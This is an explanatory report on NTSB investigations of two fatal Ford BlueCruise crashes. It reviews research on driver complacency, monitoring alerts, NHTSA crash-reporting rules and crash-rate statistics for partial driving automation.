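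In this sense, a driver who has simply stopped checking the road is misusing the automation. The NTSB uses the word more narrowly, distinguishing intentional misuse, such as texting or watching videos, from unintentional disengagement, such as mind-wandering. Its clearest example of intentional misuse is a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which a Tesla driver was playing a game on his phone while the car steered. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that drivers' minds tend to drift during monotonous tasks, and that supervising automation is often monotonous.

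The difference affects which remedies can work and what researchers can measure. The threat of losing access to the system may persuade a driver to put down a phone, but drivers don't daydream on purpose. Researchers can use video to count glances and check whether hands are on the wheel, but a driver who is thinking about something else may be looking straight ahead. Most of the evidence from real roads is therefore about visible distraction.

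Complacency is the loss of vigilance that develops when a system keeps working, so a more reliable system can make people worse at supervising it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) cites an analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that pooled 18 studies from aviation, process control and similar fields. More automation improved routine performance, but operators became less aware of the situation and had more trouble recovering when something went wrong.

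If investigators call a driver complacent only because he did not respond, they restate what happened without explaining it. People also text and daydream while driving manually, and one of the two Ford drivers was drunk. To show that automation makes inattention worse, researchers have to compare people driving with and without it.

### Brief looks and rare hazards

Some of the research the NTSB relied on is about how much a driver can learn from a short look at the road. It doesn't involve automation, but it matters here because partial automation lets drivers get by on short looks.

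In a 2019 laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues, people watched very short clips of road scenes, half of which contained a hazard. The researchers varied the length of the clips to find how long people needed to detect hazards with 80 percent accuracy. According to the NTSB, younger participants needed about 0.25 seconds and older ones about 0.45 seconds. By that standard, the San Antonio driver's 0.4-second looks at the road might have been long enough to detect a hazard.

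But hazards are far rarer on a highway. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) tested how much this rarity affects people's ability to detect hazards. They recruited 96 licensed drivers online, aged 20 to 35, and showed them dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second. Each hazard clip ended just before the driver who had filmed it visibly reacted. Participants pressed one key if they saw a hazard and another if they did not, and in most of the experiments they then saw a message saying whether they were right.

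| Clips with a hazard | Feedback | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | After every clip | 18.2% |
| 4% | After every clip | 39.7% |
| 10% | After every clip | 36.6% |
| 1% | After every clip | 56.9% |
| 50% | None after each clip | 23.6% |
| 4% | None after each clip | 26.6% |

The participants did not become worse at telling hazards from ordinary scenes. A standard measure of that ability, called d′, compares the rate of correct detections with the rate of false alarms:

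d′ = z(detections) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. In the first experiment, d′ was 2.31 when half the clips had hazards and 2.53 when 4 percent did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants were more reluctant to report a hazard when hazards were rare, so their false alarms fell from 8.6 to 1.4 percent and their misses rose. Warning people about the effect beforehand and telling them to look out for rare hazards made no significant difference.

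The 57 percent figure is less precise than it looks, because each participant saw only five hazards in that session, so one miss changed a person's score by 20 percentage points. A more serious problem is that the extra misses nearly disappeared when participants got no feedback, and drivers on a real highway get no message confirming that they were right to keep going. Kosovicheva and colleagues argue that drivers supply their own feedback, since each time they brake for nothing they learn to be less cautious. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it. In a follow-up, *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, people reported a smaller share of hazards when hazards were rare, regardless of how dangerous the hazards were. The effect persisted without feedback but was much smaller.

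In the simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers responded more slowly to hazards after a long glance inside the car, even though they had looked up before each hazard appeared and had not missed the start of the event. The delay averaged half a second, in which a car going as fast as the one in San Antonio travels 55 feet.

A simulator lets researchers time a hazard to the moment a driver looks up, which they could not safely do in traffic. But participants know that they cannot be hurt, which may make them careless, and many of them probably expect something to happen, which may make them unusually alert. Response times from a simulator are therefore better for comparing conditions than for predicting what a particular driver would have done.

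### Seeing a hazard and not acting

Victor and colleagues put 106 Volvo Cars employees behind the wheel of a real car, a Volvo XC90 that drove itself around a test track behind another car, usually at 43 mph. After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved to reveal an obstacle about three seconds away, either an inflatable stationary car or a full garbage bag. A similar swerve may have hidden the stopped cars in Philadelphia.

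| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Short and general | None | The car braked by itself |
| 2 | 16 | Written manual on the car's limits | Look at the road | 5 hit the obstacle |
| 3 | 60 | Classroom training and written material | Look at the road; half also to hold the wheel | 16 hit the obstacle |

The first experiment showed that people can quickly become less attentive when supervising a car. The researchers had told participants to watch how the car was driving and not to use their phones, but 11 of the 30 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once. The longest look away lasted almost 40 seconds, and one participant was asleep when the car reached the obstacle.

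In the second experiment, participants got a reminder if they looked away for more than 3.4 seconds at a time, or spent most of a 12-second period looking away. The reminder ended when they looked at the road for at least two seconds. These rules were stricter than Ford's and similar in kind to what the NTSB wants from carmakers. They appear to have helped, since nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. But the participants also had better instructions, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the reminders from that of the instructions.

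Five of the 16 drivers still hit the garbage bag, and all five had been looking at the road throughout the last five seconds. They rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at an average of 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 3.5 for those who avoided the bag. One said, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag."

About a week before the third experiment, participants learned that the car would not brake for certain obstacles. Some also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Victor and colleagues concluded that to supervise the car, drivers must understand that they need to act, and that looking at the threat or holding the wheel is not enough.

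This is the strongest experimental evidence that a better driver camera would not solve the whole problem. But the crash rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, where drivers who see a stopped car ahead have much stronger reasons to brake. A garbage bag poses little threat to a large SUV, and two of the five drivers who hit it said they had decided not to intervene. Some participants said a collision in a controlled test was unlikely to be dangerous, and a safety driver was also in the car. Volvo employees may trust a Volvo more than other people do, and the prototype had driven almost flawlessly for half an hour.

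The finding also does not fully fit the two Ford crashes. The San Antonio driver was barely looking at the road, and investigators could not tell whether the Philadelphia driver was looking at the road or a phone. Either driver may have failed to notice the stopped car.

### Hands-free driving in a simulator

Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, tested the kind of driving that BlueCruise allows. In a simulator at the University of Leeds, 48 drivers each made four trips along an urban road at 30 mph. They drove manually and with hands-free partial automation, by day and after dark, wearing glasses that tracked their eyes. About once a minute they met a pedestrian or an oncoming car, and in half of these events the pedestrian or car became a hazard.

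The drivers looked at the real hazards about equally soon with and without automation, but they reacted later when using it. The table gives the estimated time from the moment the event became a hazard to their first braking or steering response.

| Hazard | Manual driving | Hands-free automation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing from the left | 0.58 seconds before | 0.39 seconds after | 0.97 seconds |
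| Pedestrian crossing from the right | 0.02 seconds after | 0.66 seconds after | 0.64 seconds |
| Oncoming car turning across the road | 1.64 seconds before | 0.59 seconds before | 1.05 seconds |

Manual drivers often slowed or steered before the danger was certain, whereas drivers using automation tended to wait. Some of the delay may be the time it takes to move a hand or foot back to the controls, and some may be a decision to wait until taking over was clearly necessary. In either case, the automation did not stop people from seeing the hazard, which agrees with the Volvo experiments.

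At 75 mph, a car travels 110 feet during a one-second delay, but the result does not transfer directly to a highway. The researchers had told participants that the system could not respond to any hazard, and something happened every minute to keep them alert. Someone using BlueCruise may go for hours without intervening. The experiment therefore probably understates complacency by an unknown amount. Darkness did not significantly change the effect of automation, but the simulated street was lit and all the sessions took place during the day, so the drivers were not tired.

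Other simulator studies have found less harm. Lee and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, write that such studies show no major difference in hazard perception between manual driving and partial automation. In one, by Greenlee and colleagues, people pressed a button whenever they detected a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall performance did not differ significantly with and without automation, but it declined more steeply over the drive with automation. A short experiment could easily miss that decline. Pressing a button also measures only detection, so it would not reveal a weakness in deciding to act.

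Evidence on where hands-free drivers look is also mixed. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) cites studies in which these drivers looked less at the center of the road and glanced less often at safety-critical areas. The Leeds drivers may have done better because hazards were so frequent.

Keeping their hands on the wheel may help drivers react faster, even if it does not guarantee that they react. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Hussain and colleagues in which requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel led them to react faster when the automation failed without warning. This is compatible with the Volvo results, because a hand already on the wheel shortens the movement needed to steer, but the driver still has to decide to steer.

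### Drivers on ordinary roads

In a naturalistic study, researchers use in-car cameras to record people's everyday driving. The behavior is more realistic than in a simulator, although participants know about the cameras. According to the NTSB, Gaspar and Carney (2019) and Morando and colleagues (2021), who studied Tesla's Autopilot, both found that drivers' average and longest glances away from the road were longer with partial automation.

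In a 2021 study of how such habits develop, researchers from the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had volunteers drive a Volvo S90 with a partial automation system called Pilot Assist for four weeks. Drivers using the system were more likely to be doing something distracting with their eyes and hands in the second half of the month than in the first half or when driving manually.

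Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, repeated the analysis with groups of 10, 10 and 9 people. In the last two weeks, participants were again more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist than without it. Two of the groups got worse over the month, while the third was highly distracted with the system from the start.

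To explain this third pattern, Reagan and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have spent much of their time on roads where the system worked well. The NTSB instead cites the study as evidence that a later generation of a system, which steered for longer without interruption, led to considerably more distraction than an earlier one. Both explanations describe complacency caused by reliable automation, but groups of nine or ten people are too small to distinguish between them.

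In AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023), people who had never used partial automation paid more attention to the road with it than without it in their first session, according to the study's summary. The study combined an experiment, observation of daily commutes and surveys, and participants spent six to eight weeks getting to know one of five cars from Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo and Nissan. People are likely to watch an unfamiliar system closely, so the first-session result does not contradict the Volvo field trials. It does mean that tests of first-time users are a poor guide to how experienced owners, such as the San Antonio driver, behave.

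Unlike experiments, naturalistic studies let drivers choose when to switch on the automation, which makes its effect harder to isolate. Drivers may choose easy, empty roads where they would have looked away more anyway. Their distraction may also be less dangerous than it appears if they save long glances away for moments when the road ahead is clear. But that doesn't work when a stopped car comes into view on a road that had seemed clear, as in San Antonio.

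These studies are too small to show how much danger the extra glances add, because crashes are so rare that a few dozen people driving for a month will probably not have any. The recordings show that many drivers pay less attention, but finding out how often this leads to a collision would require much larger sets of crash data.

### Whether alerts change behavior

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, found evidence that an alert can get a driver to look up once, but that drivers can also learn from alerts how long they can look away before the next one.

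Researchers gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. The car's Autopilot system monitored drivers only through torque on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a silent message with a flashing light, then added one tone, then two. If the driver still did not respond, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed the car and disabled automated steering for the rest of the trip.

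Mueller and colleagues recorded 3,858 alerts on 1,233 trips. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, an account of the same study, reports that drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, which works out to an alert about every three miles. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds. They let 72 alerts (about 2 percent) escalate, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

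The frequency of alerts is a poor measure of how often people let go of the wheel. In about half of the cases, the driver had at least one hand on it but was not turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect. The system also missed distraction, because drivers could satisfy it by nudging the wheel while reading a phone. One Tesla owner quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* treated the alert as a reminder to nudge the wheel rather than to watch the road: "There’s been a few times I forgot to do the nudging."

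Over the month, drivers responded to alerts faster, and fewer alerts escalated in the second half. But drivers also looked away more, spent more time on other activities and triggered more first-stage alerts. Mueller and colleagues interpret this as drivers learning how much time they had before an alert escalated, and using that time.

That interpretation fits the data, but the study had no group driving without alerts. Distraction may have grown because the drivers came to trust Autopilot, and it might have grown more without alerts. The sample was also small and mostly male, and a torque sensor is easier to satisfy than a camera. The study gives reason to expect that BlueCruise users could learn Ford's rule that a very short look at the road resets the timer. It does not show that the San Antonio driver had learned it, and someone reading directions on a screen would naturally alternate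 between the screen and the road anyway.

Mueller and colleagues are hopeful about alerts despite the distraction figures. If drivers adapt to whatever the car enforces, a system that enforces the right behavior should produce better habits. Lockouts could help, since regular users find them far more unpleasant than ordinary alerts, which they consider only mildly annoying. But a system that enforces the wrong behavior, such as applying torque to the steering wheel, will train drivers to do that.

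### What owners say

Surveys can reach many more people than a study that has to equip each car with cameras, and they can ask what drivers believe. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2023), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, questioned owners of cars from three manufacturers. As Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022) reported from an early release of the results, the share who were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving varied widely:

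- 53 percent of people who used General Motors' Super Cruise
- 42 percent of people who used Tesla's Autopilot
- 12 percent of people who used Nissan's ProPILOT Assist

The NTSB gives the highest figure as 52 percent. It also reports that owners of all three makes said they were more likely to do other things while using the system than while driving manually, and believed that doing so was safer. Those most comfortable treating the car as self-driving reported the most distraction.

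These answers are evidence of attitudes, and people may misreport what they do. Drivers may say they feel comfortable napping at the wheel without ever having done it, or may hide that they text. The differences between brands are also hard to interpret. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving and ProPILOT Assist does not, which may affect how much drivers trust each system. But people who want a car that drives itself may also choose different brands from those who want occasional help. The survey did not include Ford owners.

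Trust seems to matter in experiments as well as surveys. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation* (2021), people who trusted the automation more spent more time watching videos unrelated to driving.

### Shared steering and other remedies

If reminders and instructions have limited effects, designers can try to give the driver something to do. In a system with shared, or cooperative, steering, a driver can adjust the car's position in the lane without switching the automation off. The NTSB cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura on systems that yield to a lighter touch on the wheel. The car then holds the center of the lane less precisely, and drivers can feel this, which discourages them from trusting the system too much.

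A survey by the IIHS supports the idea. The Verge Today (2024) reports that owners whose cars allowed shared steering were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Alexandra Mueller, who wrote the study, suggested that the design influences people regardless of how they think their system works. But the figures are relative reductions in what owners said they would do, and owners of different brands may differ in other ways. A trial that gave similar drivers the same car with and without shared steering would provide much stronger evidence.

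BlueCruise already allows shared steering, but this did not help in either crash. The San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver appeared to be resting her forearms on it. The NTSB notes that the benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel. The remedy therefore conflicts with hands-free driving, because most people would not want to let go of the wheel in a car that wanders enough to keep them involved.

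Victor and colleagues propose that automation should either not depend on the driver at all or leave the driver in no doubt that it is an assistance system and that he or she must lead. Hands-free partial automation is hard to fit into the second kind of design. The driver is still responsible for responding to hazards but no longer does the physical work of steering, which would otherwise be a constant reminder of that responsibility.

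## What crash reports and crash rates can show

To work out how often drivers crash while using partial automation, researchers need to know how many crashes happen nationwide with the system on and how many miles people drive with it on. The US government collects an incomplete count of the crashes and does not collect the mileage.

### Which crashes manufacturers must report

The crash figures come from reports required by NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. A manufacturer must report a serious crash if partial automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, even a failed attempt to turn the system on during that time counts. A report therefore does not prove that the automation was on at impact, since the driver may have taken over, or the system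 may have switched off, shortly before.

Whether a crash is serious enough to report depends on its outcome. On June 16, 2025, NHTSA changed the rules for partial automation.

| Outcome of the crash | Deadline before the change | Deadline since |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies | 1 day | 5 days |
| Someone goes to a hospital for treatment | 1 day | 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 1 day | 5 days |
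| An airbag deploys | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | 5 days | No report needed |

The outcome can involve any vehicle in the crash, not only the one with the automation. The NTSB writes that manufacturers must still report tow-away crashes, but the current order requires this only for Level 3 automation and above. Counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable because the later ones leave out some less serious crashes.

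NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) gives the reasons for the longer deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet the one-day limit, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly about noteworthy crashes.

The deadline runs from the day the manufacturer receives "notice" of a crash. Notice includes information from any source, such as a news story or an owner's complaint, even if the company has not verified it. A company that reports late or incompletely risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. But it can only report the crashes it hears about, and the order does not require it to build a system to detect them.

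### How Ford learned of the two crashes

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later, from an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators asked for details because the police could not get information about the driving system. Changing the reporting deadline from one day to five makes little difference when a manufacturer takes weeks to learn of a crash.

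After the Philadelphia crash, Ford's 911 Assist automatically used the driver's paired phone to alert emergency operators and give them the car's location. The car also sent crash data to Ford, but Ford had not designed those data to show whether BlueCruise was on. Ford's Telematic Two program separately transmitted the car's driving mode during the last two minutes. Ford therefore probably had data showing both that the car had crashed and whether BlueCruise was on, but in separate systems that nobody had designed to work together. In San Antonio, 911 Assist did not call, probably because the driver had never switched it on.

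Ford did not design its telematics programs to find crashes, and they do not transmit whether an airbag deployed. At least 92 percent of the incidents Ford screens come from American Road Services Company, Ford's insurance service program. Ford considers only about 8 to 14 percent of the incidents it receives potentially reportable, and must then find out whether partial automation was on.

The NTSB counted 35 reports from Ford between July 2021 and December 2025. They came from the following sources.

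| How Ford learned of the crash | Reports |
|---|---|
| The driver or a representative | 16 |
| Unknown | 11 |
| An owner's complaint to NHTSA | 2 |
| Telematics | 2 |
| Ford's search of social media | 1 |
| An NTSB inquiry | 1 |
| Another developer of automated driving | 1 |
| Ford's own test of another maker's vehicle | 1 |

Even the two telematics entries are weak evidence that Ford's system can find crashes. One involved an F-150 pickup in which Ford was testing an experimental system. In the other, the driver reported the crash, according to the written description. None of the reports with a known source clearly shows that telematics alerted Ford to an ordinary owner's crash.

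Relying on drivers to report crashes also affects which ones Ford hears about. A driver who blames the car has a reason to contact the company, while one who was drunk or looking at a phone has a reason not to. A driver who dies cannot report the crash, and relatives may not know that the automation was on.

### Why the counts cannot rank manufacturers

Three of Ford's 35 reports describe fatal crashes: the two in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and one involving a 2021 F-150. In December 2025, NHTSA's website showed 31 Ford reports, probably because the agency had decided that some of the 35 did not meet the criteria.

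Tesla reported 2,439 crashes over the same period, about 85 percent of the total. Two other manufacturers reported 99 and 60, and the remaining 17 reported no more than 31 each. These figures do not show that Tesla's systems are far more dangerous than Ford's.

One reason is that Tesla's cars automatically send it information about crashes. This technology, called telematics, was the source for 83 percent of Tesla's reports and about 74 percent of all manufacturers' reports. Tesla filed 95 percent of all the reports that came from telematics. These percentages allow a rough estimate of what the database would look like without telematics.

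| | Tesla | All other manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 2,439 | About 430 |
| From telematics | About 2,020 | About 105 |
| From other sources | About 415 | About 325 |

Without the telematics reports, Tesla's share falls from 85 percent to about 56 percent. If Tesla had lacked telematics, its share would probably have been higher than 56 percent, because it would have learned of some of those crashes in other ways. But the drop shows that much of the gap could come from how companies find out about crashes.

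The other reason is that the order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far people drive them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's page for the data, warns that a company with more reports may have more vehicles that are driven many more miles. It also warns against treating the reports as a representative sample of crashes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) calls the order "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and says the agency did not design the program for adjusted comparisons.

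The systems also perform different maneuvers. In July 2026, a Tesla Model 3 turning left across a Maryland highway failed to yield to a motorcycle, and three people died. According to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla told NHTSA that driver assistance was on. BlueCruise does not make left turns, so Ford is unlikely to report a crash in which the system was turning left.

Ford's count covers all of its partial automation, including Lane Centering Assist. The company has sold about 2.5 million vehicles with such systems, so the count amounts to one report for roughly every 70,000 vehicles over four and a half years. Many owners may seldom use the systems, but unreported crashes likely also help explain the low count.

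The same is probably true of other companies. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by NHTSA and nine manufacturers (not including Tesla) that found lane centering on 54 percent of the manufacturers' 2023 models. Such cars also have ACC, so more than half of those models could drive with partial automation. Because there are so many of these cars and so few reports, the Board concluded that many crashes are probably missing from the database.

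Tesla's reports are more numerous but less informative. NHTSA lets companies ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was on a road the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla withholds all three on virtually every report, while Ford, General Motors, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their written accounts. Lambert has been identifying Tesla's fatal crashes by comparing the remaining details with local news. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more identifications in November.

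### The counts since December 2025

Lambert reports that Tesla's monthly total rose from 135 in March 2026 to 207 in May, 209 in June and a record 236 in July. Four of the July crashes were fatal, killing seven people. Adding just these four months to the NTSB's count gives Tesla more than 3,200 reports. Lambert's investigation still put Tesla's share at about 85 percent in September and cited "nearly 4,000 crashes", which could be Tesla's total or the whole industry's.

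From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla averaged about 45 reports a month, so the July 2026 figure is five times the earlier average. The rule change cannot explain the increase, because NHTSA now requires reports of fewer kinds of crashes. More cars and miles, less attentive drivers, or a worse version of the software could explain it. Lambert accepts that Tesla's high mileage may account for its large total but considers the monthly records worrying. Without monthly mileage, the reports cannot show whether the risk per mile has risen or fallen.

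NHTSA's current crash-reporting order lasts until April 2028, and the agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. In May 2026, NHTSA rejected a proposal to drop partial automation systems from the order, saying that reports on these systems had informed many investigations.

### What crash recorders must store

Event data recorders could fill some of the gaps, since NHTSA estimates that 99.5 percent of passenger vehicles from the 2021 model year have one. US rules do not require cars to have a recorder, but they specify what an installed recorder must store. The required data describe the car's movement, such as its speed before the crash and its change in speed on impact. They do not include whether partial automation was on or whether emergency braking activated. Ford voluntarily had its recorders store a few values about emergency braking.

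In December 2024, NHTSA extended the required recording time from 5 seconds to 20 and increased the frequency from 2 readings a second to 10. A recorder will store about 200 readings of a value like speed instead of about 10. A longer record of speed and pedal use would have added little to the two Ford investigations, because it still would not have shown where the drivers were looking or what the sensors had detected.

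NHTSA had also planned a first step toward adding data about partial automation. The plan was on its regulatory agenda in fall 2024, but the agency dropped it in 2025.

Police therefore have no standard way to find out whether a car was using partial automation. The NTSB needed Ford's help to read the BlueCruise data, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitoring system. The NTSB writes that without that help, neither its investigators nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on. The NTSB doesn't investigate most crashes. If the driver doesn't mention the automation and the car sends no data to its maker, the crash probably won't appear in NHTSA's database.

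The European Union requires crash recorders to store more. According to the NTSB, they must store the state of every safety and accident-avoidance system for the 30 seconds before a crash. The rules have applied to new passenger models since July 2022 and to all new passenger vehicles since July 2024. They do not name partial automation, but a record of ACC and automatic lane steering on at the same time in effect shows that it was in use.

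A recorder like this would have let the San Antonio police confirm from the airbag module that BlueCruise was on, even though the car's BlueCruise module saved nothing. It would not necessarily have shown whether the radar had detected the Honda in that crash, or how long the Genesis hid the stopped cars in Philadelphia, because a record of which systems were on and whether emergency braking was active does not include either fact.

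### Comparing the crash rates of similar cars

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing the crash rates of otherwise similar cars with and without partial automation, instead of counting crash reports. If the cars with it crash less often, the system may be preventing crashes. Researchers don't need to know whether the automation was on in each crash to make this comparison.

The NTSB cites a 2024 study of this kind by Cicchino at the IIHS. It covered model year 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs. Cicchino compared vehicles that had partial automation with the same or similar vehicles that had only crash-avoidance features, such as FCW, AEB and lane departure warning. The analysis controlled for other differences, including headlight ratings and visibility conditions.

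The vehicles with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. Cicchino concluded that these systems are mainly convenience features, which is also how Ford describes BlueCruise.

There is good evidence that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking prevent crashes. A new car with partial automation usually has both, so it may well be safer than an older car with neither, even if partial automation itself prevents no crashes. Cicchino compared cars that all had crash-avoidance features to look for an additional benefit from partial automation, and found none.

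The result is weaker evidence about what happens while the system is on. Suppose owners use partial automation for 20 percent of their miles, and it prevents a quarter of the crashes they would otherwise have had in those miles. If crashes are equally common in all their driving, the overall reduction is only 5 percent:

0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

The true figure would be even lower, because people use these systems mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. A study could easily miss a decrease or an increase this small, so the result does not show that partial automation is harmless either.

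The study's vehicles are also a poor match for the Mach-E because they came out years before BlueCruise, with older sensors and without its hands-free mode. Newer sensors might prevent more crashes, but a system that drives well for longer may also lead people to watch the road less. The study cannot show which effect is larger in a 2022 Ford.

### A billion hands-free miles

Ford has published a figure that seems to allow a more direct test. In December 2026, Dnistran reported that drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise since 2021, a total Ford said it had reached earlier that fall. Dividing Ford's three reported fatal crashes by that mileage gives a favorable result:

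3 fatal crashes ÷ 1 billion miles = 3 per billion miles

The US interstate system is the closest match to Ford's Blue Zones. In recent years it has had roughly five to six fatal crashes per billion vehicle miles, so 5.5 is a reasonable figure for comparison. On these numbers, BlueCruise looks a little over half as dangerous as ordinary interstate driving.

But three crashes are too few to rule out luck. If hands-free driving were exactly as dangerous as the interstate average, a billion miles would produce 5.5 fatal crashes on average, and sometimes more or fewer. The Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, gives the chance of three or fewer:

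e^(−5.5) × (1 + 5.5 + 5.5²/2 + 5.5³/6) ≈ 0.20

A system no safer than the average would therefore do this well about one time in five. Based on three crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate is about 0.6 to 8.8 per billion miles, so BlueCruise could be much safer than the interstate average or considerably more dangerous.

The figures also cover different periods. The count of fatal crashes ends in December 2025, but the mileage continues into fall 2026. Ford said use of BlueCruise rose 88 percent in 2025. If use grew at that rate every year, only about 600 million of the billion miles came before the end of 2025. The table shows how much the result depends on this assumption and two others.

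| Assumption | Fatal crashes | Miles | Rate per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's figures as they stand | 3 | 1 billion | 3.0 |
| Only the two crashes known to be hands-free | 2 | 1 billion | 2.0 |
| All three crashes, with mileage to December 2025 | 3 | 600 million | 5.0 |
| The same, plus one fatal crash that Ford missed | 4 | 600 million | 6.7 |

One missing report would thus put BlueCruise's rate above the interstate average. A report could realistically be missing, given how Ford learned of the two Mach-E crashes.

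Ford's crash reports include the hands-required mode and Lane Centering Assist as well as hands-free driving, but its billion miles are hands-free only. The F-150 crash therefore belongs in a crash rate based on those miles only if the truck was in hands-free mode.

Even with complete reports, a comparison with the interstate average would favor Ford. Blue Zones leave out stretches with tight curves or unsuitable lanes. Drivers may take over in heavy rain or confusing traffic, so the hardest miles would count as manual driving. Cars with BlueCruise are also new and have emergency braking, while the interstate average includes old cars, trucks and motorcycles.

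One difference in how crashes are counted biases the comparison against Ford. A fatal crash between two cars counts once in the interstate rate, but it would count against each car in a record of that car's crashes. A typical vehicle is therefore involved in more than 5.5 fatal crashes per billion miles. Ford's record should be compared with that higher figure, because Ford has to report a fatal crash even if another driver ran into the BlueCruise car.

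Ford's mileage total also does not separate the versions of BlueCruise. Both Mach-Es had version 1.0. According to Dnistran, the most common user now drives an F-150 with version 1.4, which Ford says stays on eight times longer than the first version. Ford put more than half a million vehicles with BlueCruise on the road in 2025 alone. Version 1.0 may therefore account for a small part of the billion miles and for at least two of the three fatal crashes.

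More driving will reduce the uncertainty only slowly. If the true rate were three fatal crashes per billion miles, Ford would need more than three billion miles before the confidence interval excluded a rate of 5.5. Airbag deployments are far more common, so Ford could estimate their rate much sooner, but it would first have to learn about all of them. It would also need to compare that rate with the rate for manual driving in the same vehicles on the same roads.

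### The inquiry into openpilot

Crash reports too incomplete to give a crash rate can still show a recurring type of crash. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into openpilot, driving software from Comma.ai. It runs on a device that owners add to an ordinary car, where it controls steering and speed while a camera monitors the driver. The device is in more than 30,000 vehicles, according to TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe*, and works with over 350 models.

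Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the inquiry covers five crashes in which three people died and 11 others were injured. The cars hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane. One of the fatal crashes appears to be a collision in Louisiana in February 2026. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car parked in the left lane with its warning lights on, killing two passengers in the back of the Toyota.

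Comma.ai warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane may affect openpilot's cruise control, and that the software limits how hard it can brake. Ford's cruise control has a similar weakness at high speed. But the Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot that other developers had modified, so the original software may not be responsible for that crash.

Five crashes among 30,000 vehicles are not enough to calculate a crash rate, because nobody has published how far the owners drove with openpilot on. NHTSA grouped these crashes because they were alike, so they also do not show what share of openpilot crashes involve stopped vehicles. They do show that the problem is not limited to Ford's design, because a car with a different maker, software and driver monitoring system also hit a stationary vehicle, in this case one with its warning lights on.

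## How the Board divided responsibility

The Board determined the cause of each crash from its own evidence rather than from crash statistics, which cannot show why a particular one happened. Both times, it put the driver's failure to respond first, then listed contributing factors without saying how much each one mattered.

### The two statements of cause

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
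| Probable cause | The driver did not respond to the stationary Honda | The driver did not respond to the stationary cars |
| Reasons for the lack of response | Distraction, likely from the navigation system, stemming from overreliance on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving | Impairment from alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis; distraction, likely from a phone, stemming from overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it |
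| Contributing factors | The partial automation system, including AEB, could not detect and respond to the Honda; the Honda was in the center lane, perhaps because its driver was impaired | The driver was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone; Ford had not adequately integrated its speed control with BlueCruise |

The contributing factor involving Ford in the San Antonio crash was a technical limitation, and the Board does not say that Ford should have overcome it. In the Philadelphia crash, it was Ford's design choice to let drivers use BlueCruise without an existing function that could limit the car's speed.

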